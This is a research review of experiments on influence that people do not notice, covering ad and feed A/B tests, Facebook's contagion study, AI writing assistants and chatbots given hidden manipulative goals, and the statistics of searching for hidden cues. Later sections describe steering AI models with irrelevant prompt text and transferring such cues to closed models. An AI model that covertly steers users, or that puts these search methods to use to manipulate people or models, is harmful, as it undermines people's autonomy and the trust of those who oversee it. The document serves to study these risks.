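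Two of Bing's most valuable small changes remain secret. According to the paper, each took days to develop and raised ad revenue by about $100 million a year. They may have been ordinary, but outsiders cannot check whether they worked by confusing people or by helping them.

Companies can also misunderstand their own results. Marissa Mayer, then at Google, described a test in which showing 30 search results instead of 10 cut traffic and revenue by 20%. She blamed the extra half second the page took to load. By Bing's measurements, a half-second delay would reduce revenue by only about 3%, so Kohavi and colleagues suspect that the balance between ads and ordinary results mattered more.

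In another case, Bing added a script that should have slowed its page slightly, and recorded more clicks. The count rose because the script gave browsers more time to report each click, not because users clicked more. An optimizer would have kept the script, so even a reliable improvement in a score may not come from influencing users.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the best-known test of unnoticed influence on a live service. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed which friends' posts 689,003 people saw in the News Feed, the site's main page. A word-counting program classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. It classed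 46.8% of posts as positive and 22.4% as negative.

For some users, the feed hid positive posts, each with a 10% to 90% chance of being left out at each viewing, depending on the user. For other users, it hid negative posts in the same way. For two comparison groups, it hid a similar number of posts chosen at random. The hidden posts were still visible on the pages of the friends who wrote them.

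Kramer and colleagues then counted the emotional words in what the users wrote. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something that week.

| Posts the feed left out | Change in share of positive words | Change in share of negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02) | +0.04 points (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 points (d = 0.008) | −0.07 points (d = 0.02) |

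The d of 0.001, which the paper highlights as its smallest effect, is probably a misprint for 0.01. The standard formula for converting test statistics into effect sizes reproduces the paper's other three figures but gives 0.0097 for this one.

For one person, these effects are tiny. Users wrote about 200 words each during the week, so a drop of 0.1 percentage points means one fewer positive word in about five weeks. Across a group of 155,000 people, that is roughly 30,000 fewer positive words in a week. We also can't tell from the average how the effect was distributed. A shift of d = 0.02 in everyone would produce the same average as a shift of two standard deviations in 1% of users and none in the rest, and the second case would be much more worrying.

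The main scientific objection is that Facebook measured users' words rather than their feelings. A word count scores "not happy" much like "happy". Users who saw fewer cheerful posts may have felt that posting something cheerful would be out of place, or had fewer pleasant topics to respond to. Kramer and colleagues argue that people were not simply copying words, because removing negative posts also made their own posts more positive. That is evidence against simple copying, but a change in topics or in what seemed appropriate could produce the same pattern without changing anyone's mood.

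The paper says that people came to feel the same emotions "without their awareness", but Facebook did not ask them what they had noticed or how they felt. Users could not have known which posts were missing, but someone who became slightly gloomier after reading gloomy posts might well have been able to explain why.

The experiment also caused an ethical dispute. Kramer and colleagues treated users' acceptance of Facebook's general data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them worked or studied, had decided that its review program did not cover the project because Facebook ran it for internal purposes. In July 2014 the journal published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which its editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects. He was still concerned that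 the study may not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

People wrote 3.3% fewer words when the feed left out positive posts, and 0.3% fewer when it left out negative ones. An optimizer scored on how much people post would therefore tend to keep positive posts, and could change the emotional tone of what users write without anyone intending it.

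### Turning off the feed algorithm

Later experiments changed the order of the whole feed and asked people about their opinions. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied consenting users of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. They gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, instead of the usual algorithmic one. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms and less uncivil content on Facebook. After three months, their political knowledge, their views on issues and their feelings about the two parties had not changed significantly.

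According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, two related experiments had similar results: political attitudes did not change when researchers reduced content from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a paper from the same project, discloses that Meta paid the costs of the research.

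An independent experiment on X found an effect in one direction only. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm had these effects:

- Engagement with X rose by 0.14 standard deviations.
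- Opinions on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.
- Party loyalty and hostility toward the other party did not change.

People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed showed no significant change in any of these. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after they turned it off. That could also explain the earlier results from Facebook and Instagram, where researchers tested only the effect of turning the algorithm off.

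The explanation is plausible, but the effect was found in about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed, and they may have reacted differently from other users for reasons the researchers did not measure. The effect also appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, so the algorithm may have moved people further in a direction they already leaned.

Participants knew which feed they were using, since the researchers paid them to stay on it. The researchers surveyed participants' opinions but did not measure whether participants thought the feed had changed those opinions. Participants could see the conservative posts, but if the feed did change their opinions, they may not have noticed the posts' influence or the algorithm's role in choosing them.

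### Effects on clicks and effects on beliefs

Optimizers routinely increase clicks and time spent, because these are what they measure, but even this success may depend on circumstances. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a modeling study, estimates that a chronological feed would reduce engagement on average but increase it in about a third of months.

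Evidence that feeds change beliefs is weaker and more mixed. On X, opinions on current events changed about as much as engagement did, but party loyalty did not change. People have usually held their party loyalty for years, and many have only weak opinions about recent news. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, a set of experiments with YouTube recommendations, found little immediate change in attitudes.

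Researchers can change people's feelings about the opposing political party by selecting posts for that purpose. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. An AI model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party. The extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others.

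Afterwards, people who had seen fewer such posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group did on a 100-degree scale. Those who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The true effects could be close to zero or almost twice as large as these estimates. During the week, anger fell by about five points out of 100 among people who saw fewer of the posts and rose by about five among those who saw more, but the changes in emotion were no longer detectable after the experiment.

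Piccardi and colleagues also asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience of X. Of all participants, 74.2% noticed no impact, and others guessed at changes that had not happened. This is the closest any of these feed experiments came to testing awareness. But the 74.2% figure includes the comparison groups, whose feeds the extension had not reordered. The question was also not about feelings toward the other party, so someone could have missed the reordering and still known that angry posts were making them angry.

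An optimizer would find this effect only if hostile posts also increase engagement. People who saw more of them reshared 1.07% of posts, while their comparison group reshared 0.52%, but with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. A platform with millions of users could easily test whether it is real. If it is, a feed optimized for reshares would show more hostile posts, and colder feelings toward the other party would be a side effect.

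All of these experiments compare individuals on a platform that otherwise stays the same, so they miss any effect that reaches everyone. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that ranking can also change what people write, by rewarding some kinds of posts with more attention. If people write angrier posts in response, users with chronological feeds will see those posts too, and comparing them with users on ranked feeds will not detect the change.

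## Experiments that asked people whether they noticed an AI's influence

Several experiments on unrecognized influence from AI assistants have come closer to testing awareness than Piccardi's feed experiment did. They measured how far people's opinions or choices moved and collected some evidence of what those people knew about it.

People can be unaware of an AI's influence in more than one way. They may see that an assistant is arguing for the death penalty without realizing that it has changed their mind, or they may know they took an assistant's advice but not that an advertiser paid for it.

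### Slanted writing suggestions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others got text suggestions as they wrote from an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Everyone then answered a survey about social media, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts.

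*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who wrote with an AI assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, they were also significantly more likely to say they shared the assistant's opinion. The survey is better evidence that their opinions changed, because someone in a hurry might accept a suggestion without believing it. But people might have answered the survey to match what they had just written.

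A larger follow-up, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), used more serious questions in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). People's survey answers again moved toward the assistant's position, by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 (Particle.news, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*). If answers had a standard deviation of about one point, that would be a Cohen's d of about 0.5.

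The shift also appeared in people who did not accept the suggested text, so a wish to be consistent with their own writing probably does not explain all of it.

Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were slanted. Most found them reasonable and did not realize that their attitudes had changed. Warnings about possible bias did not meaningfully reduce the shift.

"Reasonable" is a hard answer to interpret, though, because people will probably call an argument reasonable whether it has just persuaded them or they agreed with it all along. Asking people which side the assistant favored would separate those who missed the slant from those who saw it and agreed. People's denials that they had changed are better evidence of unnoticed influence, but some of them were probably correct, as with the shoppers and the stockings.

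### Biased judgments that people absorb

An AI can also shift people's judgments without making an argument. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people briefly saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these answers, and it answered "sad" 65% of the time. The network relied on the small bias because this helped it predict noisy answers.

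Another 50 people then judged new groups of faces. After each judgment they saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their first answers, given before they saw the network's, were "sad" 49.9% of the time at the start and 61.4% of the time in the last block of trials. Nobody had designed the network to influence people, and it only gave its own answers.

The label "AI" contributed to the effect. When the researchers told people that the same network was another participant, the figure in the last block was only 55.3%. Tomaino (2026) describes a possible reason in *From People to Prompts*. Participants debated everyday questions with a language model that some of them believed was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they thought it could not change its mind, and it persuaded them more.

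Glickman and Sharot tested awareness in a separate experiment. They had 120 people estimate what percentage of moving dots were going to the right while working with three simple algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one made random errors. With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates became about 2 points too high on average (d = 0.28). In a follow-up where 50 people worked with only that algorithm for longer, the bias reached about 5 points.

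Participants then rated how much each algorithm had influenced them. They said the accurate one had influenced them more than the biased one, although Glickman and Sharot calculated that the two effects were equal. That calculation is debatable because it puts gains in accuracy and gains in bias on the same scale. But participants also rated the biased algorithm about as influential as the random one, which had not made their estimates significantly more biased. They seem to have judged each algorithm's influence by how good the algorithm looked, not by how much it had changed their estimates.

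Glickman and Sharot conclude that people were unaware of the biased algorithm's strong effect. But the ratings show only that people underestimated this effect relative to that of a better algorithm.

### Assistants with hidden goals

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots a hidden goal. The 233 participants imagined a situation, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, and rated four options. One option was clearly best, and the others each had a serious drawback, such as a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. They then discussed the options with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again.

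In one group, the chatbot's instructions offered it 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option and 50 for either of the other harmful ones. In a second group, the chatbot also received a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. In a third, it was told to help the person.

| Chatbot | Switched to a harmful purchase | Switched to a harmful way of coping |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
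| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% rather than 28.3% for purchases with the helpful chatbot, but only 28.3% fits the effect sizes in the main text. With either figure, the hidden goal made a large difference and the list of tactics had no additional effect.

Some participants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment commented that they suspected a hidden motive, although they were not asked about one. Among those choosing purchases, 13.2% did so when the chatbot had only a hidden goal, 28.9% when it also had a list of tactics, and none when it was the helpful chatbot. The first two figures are about 5 and 11 people, so the difference between them could be chance. Among those discussing emotional problems, no more than 10% in any group mentioned a hidden motive.

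These percentages are minimums, because people can be suspicious without mentioning it. The researchers also point out that most participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful, but people can find a chatbot helpful and still notice that it is pushing them. The choices were imaginary and the products had no brand names, so participants had little to rely on except the product descriptions and the chatbot.

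Undisclosed advertising is a more ordinary kind of hidden goal. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its answers*, Tang and Shin (2026) report that many participants in their research said the AI had influenced them and affected their decisions. This is consistent with the title, because people expect advice to affect their decisions and can readily admit that it did without knowing that part of it was an advertisement.

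A chatbot can also use data about people without their knowledge. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argue with a chatbot that took the opposite side. In some conversations, the headset sent the chatbot data on the person's heart rate and pupil size. People moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without. People knew about the sensing in half of the conversations, and the researchers found no clear difference in the data's effect between when people knew and when they didn't.

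The heartbeat data itself may not have caused the effect. When the chatbot received the data, it was also told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and it asked fewer questions. Giving the chatbot either the person's own heartbeat data or someone else's, with the same instructions, would show whether the sensing mattered.

### Pointing out the manipulation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as pushing people toward risky decisions when they asked about managing money. For 238 of them, an interface called DISARM interrupted the conversation after the third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM tagged manipulative replies, and users could click on a tagged reply to see the suspicious phrase, the name of the tactic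 and the goal it might serve.

People without the interface moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for people with it (d = 0.50).

Before revealing the goal, Smith and colleagues asked both groups about the chatbot. On a scale from 1 to 7, people without the interface rated its advice 4.30 for bias on average, slightly above the middle, and rated their agreement that it had good intentions at 5.02. On average, they seem to have sensed some bias without suspecting a harmful motive. People with the interface gave average ratings of 5.55 for bias and 3.51 for good intentions. The researchers also asked participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to achieve, which is a better test of awareness, but did not analyze the answers in the paper.

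The interface may protect people less than the 12-point difference suggests, because people who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may be reluctant to report that it changed their minds. No group used the interface with an honest chatbot, so the experiment did not test whether such warnings make people reject good advice.

DISARM also had an advantage that an ordinary user would lack, because the chatbot planned each tactic before writing and the interface took its labels from that plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to label replies from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all.

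Other warnings have done much less. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested chatbots that argue people out of conspiracy theories, and reports that telling people beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans. Labels saying that AI had written a message made no difference to how persuasive it was, although most people believed the labels. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that teaching people about AI gave them some protection.

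People probably discount an argument when a warning gives them a reason to. Knowing that a machine wrote a message, or that the message is meant to persuade, gives them little reason to doubt its facts. They have much more reason when a label points to a particular sentence and names a harmful motive behind it. The warnings about writing assistants were closer to the first kind of warning, since they mentioned possible bias in general.

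### Eight weeks of covert political argument

All of the experiments so far put people in front of the influence and measured them soon afterwards. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens over a longer period of ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions in a preregistered experiment:

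- A chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- An unmodified chatbot.
- An unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a two-answer question, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

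If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.12. Accounting for people's earlier views would make the test more sensitive, but 0.034 may still be too small to tell from zero.

This is the most realistic test of covert persuasion by a chatbot so far, and it counts strongly against the idea that a chatbot can quietly change its users' politics just by having a hidden agenda. It does not show that hiding an intention makes an argument weaker, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the user to bring up the topic, while the open conversation was entirely about it. Velez and colleagues similarly argue that chatbots in the real world cannot force people into long political debates, so experiments that assign people to such debates probably overstate the danger.

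AI has become very good at open persuasion under those conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. On British political issues, the AI moved people's views by about 14 percentage points, while debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions moved them by about 8. In another test, people could donate part of a £1 bonus. A conversation with the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

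The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters.

Even when the persuasion was argued openly like this, people missed part of it. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Similarly, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that people a chatbot had argued into a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative than people it had argued out of one, and trusted AI more afterwards.

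Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong persuasion found in studies has not appeared in the real world. The eight-week result fits that view. But the lack of visible cases is weaker evidence against covert influence, because no one would notice a 1-point shift without a comparison group.

### Why the results differ so much

| Study | Hidden from users | Effect | Evidence on awareness |
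|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Slant of a writing assistant | About 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 | Survey; a majority unaware of the slant |
| Glickman and Sharot, dots | An algorithm's consistent error | About 2 percentage points (d = 0.28) | Ratings of influence; biased algorithm underrated |
| Sabour and colleagues, purchases | Goal of promoting a harmful option | 61.4% switched to a harmful option, against 28.3% | Unprompted comments; 13.2% suspicious |
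| Smith and colleagues | Harmful goal | 15.3 points out of 100, or 3.3 with labels | Ratings of bias and intentions |
| Velez and colleagues | Instruction to argue against the user's view | 0.034 standard deviations, about 1 percentage point | No figure given with the main results |

The effects are largest where people had little or no prior opinion, as with a cloud of moving dots or an unbranded fitness tracker. Smith and colleagues chose beliefs that had shifted easily in earlier research and offered each participant the ones they were least sure about. Velez and colleagues, by contrast, had their chatbot argue against a view the person already held. Prior opinion cannot explain the whole difference in effects, though, because one open conversation still changed people's views on the same policy.

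The amount of exposure probably matters more. Participants in the face experiment saw the network's answer 300 times in one session, and their bias grew during it. Eight weeks with a chatbot may include only a few conversations about a given economic policy. A model's slant may have even less effect if the model never argues for it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's own political leaning had no detectable effect on people who used it for information, while a model told to argue for one side did influence them.

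These effects also fade with time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The experiments with writing assistants and hidden goals measured people right after the task, so their effects might also have shrunk within weeks. A covert chatbot that people use every day could renew its effect, but only if the topic keeps coming up.

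None of these systems was optimized to go unnoticed. Most only followed written instructions. Sabour and colleagues told their chatbot in its prompt that it could earn points, but they did not use the points to train it.

Smith and colleagues came closest to optimizing a chatbot for influence that people don't notice, though they adjusted it by hand. Participants in a pilot study had often recognized that the first version was manipulating them, so the researchers made the next version subtler. An optimizer could repeat that step thousands of times, scoring each version on how much it influenced people and how little they suspected. This might produce tactics that do well on both measures, or the tactics people fail to notice might also barely influence them.

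## How much data a search for hidden channels would need

An optimizer that tries thousands of versions on real people needs enough people to tell a version that works from one that did well by chance. The number of people needed depends mainly on the size of the effect and rises steeply as the effect gets smaller.

### People needed to test one cue

In an A/B test with n people in each group, luck alone makes the difference between the two averages vary by a typical amount, the standard error. Measured in the same units as d, it is √(2/n). Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* uses this to derive the number of people needed:

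1. By the usual standard, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Luck alone produces one that large 5% of the time.
2. To have an 80% chance of passing that cutoff, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total.
3. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives 2 × 2.8²/d², or about 16/d² people per group.

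Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, recommended memorizing the rule in the paper's title. Because the rule divides by the square of the effect size, an effect half as large takes four times as many people to detect.

| Effect size (d) | People per version, one cue | People per version, 1,000 cues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 | 120,000 |
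| 0.001 | 16 million | 48 million |

The last column uses a stricter cutoff, explained below. An ordinary psychology laboratory can recruit enough people for the first two rows. The third row needs a busy website, and the fourth needs one of the largest platforms.

The amount of data needed also depends on which behavior the search uses as feedback. Lewis and Rao (2015) analyzed 25 large advertising experiments and found that the standard deviation of individuals' purchases is often ten times the average. At that level of noise, a 1% rise in sales has a d of only 0.001. Clicks are less noisy, so a search scored on clicks would find channels sooner, but those channels might not increase sales.

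### People needed to test a thousand cues

A search for hidden channels would test many cues, and most would presumably do nothing. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 cues have an effect of d = 0.02 and the rest have none. With 40,000 people per version and the usual cutoff of p < 0.05, the tests would detect about 40 of the 50 real effects. About 48 of the cues with no effect would also pass by chance, so more than half of the apparent discoveries would be false.

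The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. Each useless cue then has at most a 0.005% chance of passing, which raises the cutoff from 1.96 to 4.06 standard errors. The formula becomes 2 × (4.06 + 0.84)²/d², or about 48/d². For d = 0.02, that is 120,000 people per version, only three times as many as a test of a single cue needs.

Testing 1,000 cues separately, each on its own 240,000 people, would take 240 million people. A service can instead test them all on the same 240,000 people by randomizing every cue at once. For each user, the software makes a separate random choice about each cue, such as whether the buttons have round or square corners or whether the headline ends in a question mark. To measure the effect of the corners, it compares the roughly 120,000 users who got round ones with the roughly 120,000 who got square ones.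 Each of the other 999 cues appears about equally often in both groups, so their effects roughly cancel out.

This works if each cue has about the same effect whatever else is on the page. If one cue works only in combination with another, its average effect will understate what the pair can do. A thousand cues form 499,500 pairs, and checking all of them for an extra effect of 0.02 would take about 1.5 million people. A large platform could do that, but there are 166 million groups of three, and the number keeps growing for larger groups.

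An optimizer also doesn't need to know which cues work. It could show randomized pages to just 10,000 people and keep whichever setting of each cue scored better, however small the difference. The choice wouldn't matter for a useless cue, and if a cue had an effect of 0.02, the better setting would win about 84% of the time. If 50 of the 1,000 cues worked, the finished page would beat a randomly chosen one by about d = 0.34 on average, more than the effect of Ascend's winning page. Nobody could tell from the data which cues were responsible, because almost none would have passed a significance test.

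The search may be harder than this calculation implies, because it assumes that 50 such cues exist and that their effects still add up when all of them push in the same direction. If only five worked, the gain would be 0.034.

### Why the winners look too good

The same search would greatly overestimate its gains. With 10,000 people, a useless cue would appear by chance to have an effect of about 0.016 in one direction or the other. The optimizer always keeps the direction that looks better, so it would count 950 chance differences as gains. Its estimates would add up to a predicted advantage of about eight standard deviations for the finished page over a random one, when the true figure is 0.34.

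This is the winner's curse, which also made Ascend's best page score slightly higher during the search than in the test afterwards. Checking the finished page takes little data, since about 140 new people per version are enough to detect an effect of 0.34.

Companies and researchers often skip this step. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) discusses a website's report that a new page design had raised the share of visitors taking a desired action by 337%. The test had about 80 visitors per version, and 3 took the action with the old design and 12 with the new one. The result was statistically significant, but a test that small had only about a 3% chance of detecting a realistic improvement. Even with an optimistic assumption about how often new designs work, Kohavi and colleagues calculate a 63% chance that the result was false.

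Rounded corners, one of the features Ascend varied, are a cue that few visitors would think to mention. A 2023 paper in a marketing journal reported that changing square elements to rounded ones raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the comparison on the website of SeaWorld Orlando and two Norwegian shopping sites, each with 1.9 to 2.9 million users. Clicks rose by 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, but none of the increases was statistically significant.

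If the true effect were 2%, a significant result from a test of 919 visits would exaggerate it about 28-fold on average. If it were 0.21%, the average across the three new tests, the exaggeration would be more than 200-fold. Even with 7.1 million users in total, Kohavi and colleagues could not tell whether rounded corners have any effect. Some cues may therefore have effects too small for even a large company to confirm one at a time.

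### How irrelevant words can control an AI model

Researchers have carried out a search like this on AI models. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, put irrelevant text before a question and searched for the versions of that text that most changed the answer. They used four kinds of text:

- A list of ten animals, chosen from 200.
- A story about a walk in the woods, with ten ways of phrasing each of its 20 sentences.
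- The same story with typos, where each sentence had six variants.
- A block of technical data, such as a time and a region, with 12 fields and six options for each.

One of three questions followed: whether the model preferred 5 or 7, whether it is right to harm one person to prevent five greater harms, or whether the model was conscious. The method was simple:

1. They gave a model 12,000 random versions of the text and read off the exact probability of each answer.
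2. They converted the probabilities into log-odds. The odds of "yes" are its probability divided by that of "no", and the log-odds are their logarithm. On this scale, cues that each multiply the odds by some factor have effects that add up.
3. They fitted an additive model, which gives every word or phrase a score and predicts the answer from the sum of the scores.
4. They combined the highest-scoring options to push the answer one way and the lowest-scoring to push it the other way. They then measured the 100 most promising texts in each direction and kept the most extreme.

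If twenty cues each raise the odds of a "yes" by half, together they raise them more than 3,000-fold, enough to turn a 6% chance into 99.5%. Boix-Adsera and Tessler got a similar result with Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, using a version of the story only six sentences long. The share of its answers that called harming one person right rose from 6% with the original wording to 99.93% with a paraphrase that had the same meaning.

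Across 16 models, the additive predictions typically explained about 75% of the variation between new random texts. The gap between the two extreme texts was about ten times the standard deviation of the random ones. Most of the effects came from many small contributions, but in the technical data, a field reading "priority: 5" could account for much of a model's preference for the number 5. The animal lists reversed the usual answer in most cases, but some models favored one answer so strongly that no text changed it.

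Adding up the effects of separate cues would produce roughly this tenfold range anyway. With 20 equal cues that are each either present or absent, the two extremes are about nine standard deviations apart, because random texts almost never have all their cues pointing in the same direction. It is more surprising that the random variation caused by irrelevant text was already large enough for a tenfold range to reverse the answers.

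Some of the winning cues make sense in hindsight. In one model, lists with wasps, rats, vipers and vultures led to a "yes" on harming one person, while lists with penguins and red pandas led to a "no". A person who saw both lists might well guess which led to which answer. Chimpanzees and dolphins made several models more likely to say they were conscious. The typos and paraphrases have no such obvious theme and come closer to a channel nobody would have thought to try.

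Larger commercial models that reason before answering were also susceptible. Changing the ten animals took Claude Sonnet 5 from never saying it was conscious to always saying so. With typos, GPT-5.6-terra's rate of "yes" answers to the question about harm went from 31% to 87%. Boix-Adsera and Tessler measured these percentages with 100 fresh answers per text, which avoids the winner's curse. But they picked combinations of model and question where the answer was not already nearly certain, so the examples don't show how common the weakness is.

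Texts designed for one model often pushed others in the same direction, especially models from the same family. The transfer was reliable for animal lists and some paraphrases and technical data, but not for typos. Texts could transfer because models learn similar associations from similar text. If so, an attacker could search on a freely available model and use the results on one that is harder to query.

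Boix-Adsera and Tessler call these cues "subliminal" because they are irrelevant to the question, although the model processes every word. Their usage differs from "subliminal learning", in which one AI model picks up traits from another through seemingly unrelated training data. Subliminal learning changes the model itself, whereas the cues change the text it is given.

### How people differ from AI models as subjects

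An AI model is a nearly ideal subject for such a search. Researchers can reset it after every question, so earlier questions don't affect its answers. They can ask it the same question thousands of times, and with many models they can read the probability of each answer directly. They then need only two queries, one with a cue and one without, to find that the cue raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 51%. Detecting the same difference in people, who each give a single yes or no, takes about 40,000 people with the cue and another 40,000 without it.

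But noisy answers alone would not stop a search. Boix-Adsera and Tessler could not see the commercial reasoning models' probabilities, so they had to work from single answers, as they would with people. They used 2,500 random lists for Claude Sonnet 5 and 12,000 random texts for GPT-5.6-terra, with one answer to each. A popular website could collect that many responses in minutes.

More importantly, all 2,500 answers came from the same unchanging subject. A website would get one answer each from 2,500 people with different tastes, moods and reasons for visiting. Random assignment prevents these differences from favoring either version, but they add noise. A cue may also have opposite effects on different people, so one that attracts half of the users and puts off the other half could strongly influence everyone and still have an average effect of zero.

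Software that tried to learn each person's reactions separately would have too little data. Even if an app recorded 100 comparable choices a day, it would need more than two years to find a single cue with an effect of 0.02 on one person if that person's choices were as noisy as a whole population's, and by then the person might have changed. People also remember what they have seen, so a cue may work differently the tenth time, and testing one version can affect how someone responds to the next.

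The tenfold range does not carry over either. If irrelevant cues on a page normally shift people's choices at random by 0.01 standard deviations, a search that reached ten times that would shift them by 0.1 standard deviations. That could be worth a lot to a company, but it is far too small to turn a "no" into an almost certain "yes".

### Whether weak cues add up in people

No one has shown that many weak, irrelevant cues add up in people as they do in AI models. The closest experiment used cues that were relevant to the task but hard to see. In *How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making* (2011), de Lange, van Gaal and colleagues showed 16 people five masked arrows in a row and asked whether most pointed left or right. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of arrows that agreed, and reached 73% when all five did. A second group's confidence stayed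 close to that of a pure guess and was hardly higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

When the arrows were easy to see, the more the earlier ones agreed, the less the last one influenced the decision, so the effects did not simply add up. This is discouraging for a search that relies on visible cues, because people may give less weight to each additional cue once they are leaning one way. However, participants were deliberately weighing the arrows as evidence, so the result may not apply to details that people don't weigh this way, such as the corners of a button.

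Combining unseen stimuli may also reveal them. Pang and Elntib (2021), in *Strongly masked content retained in memory made accessible through repetition*, flashed a masked letter once, five times or ten times. People who had to choose which letter it was were right 35% of the time after one flash, 61% after five and 66% after ten, and they reported seeing it more clearly with repetition. The benefit mostly disappeared when the flashes were more than 0.7 seconds apart, so flashes close enough together to reinforce each other were also easier to notice.

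Unseen cues seem to have even less influence on decisions that take some thought. *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* reports that masked stimuli guided simple decisions correctly 58% of the time. Accuracy fell to 54% when people also had to take visible information into account, and it was no better than chance when they had to reason logically as well.

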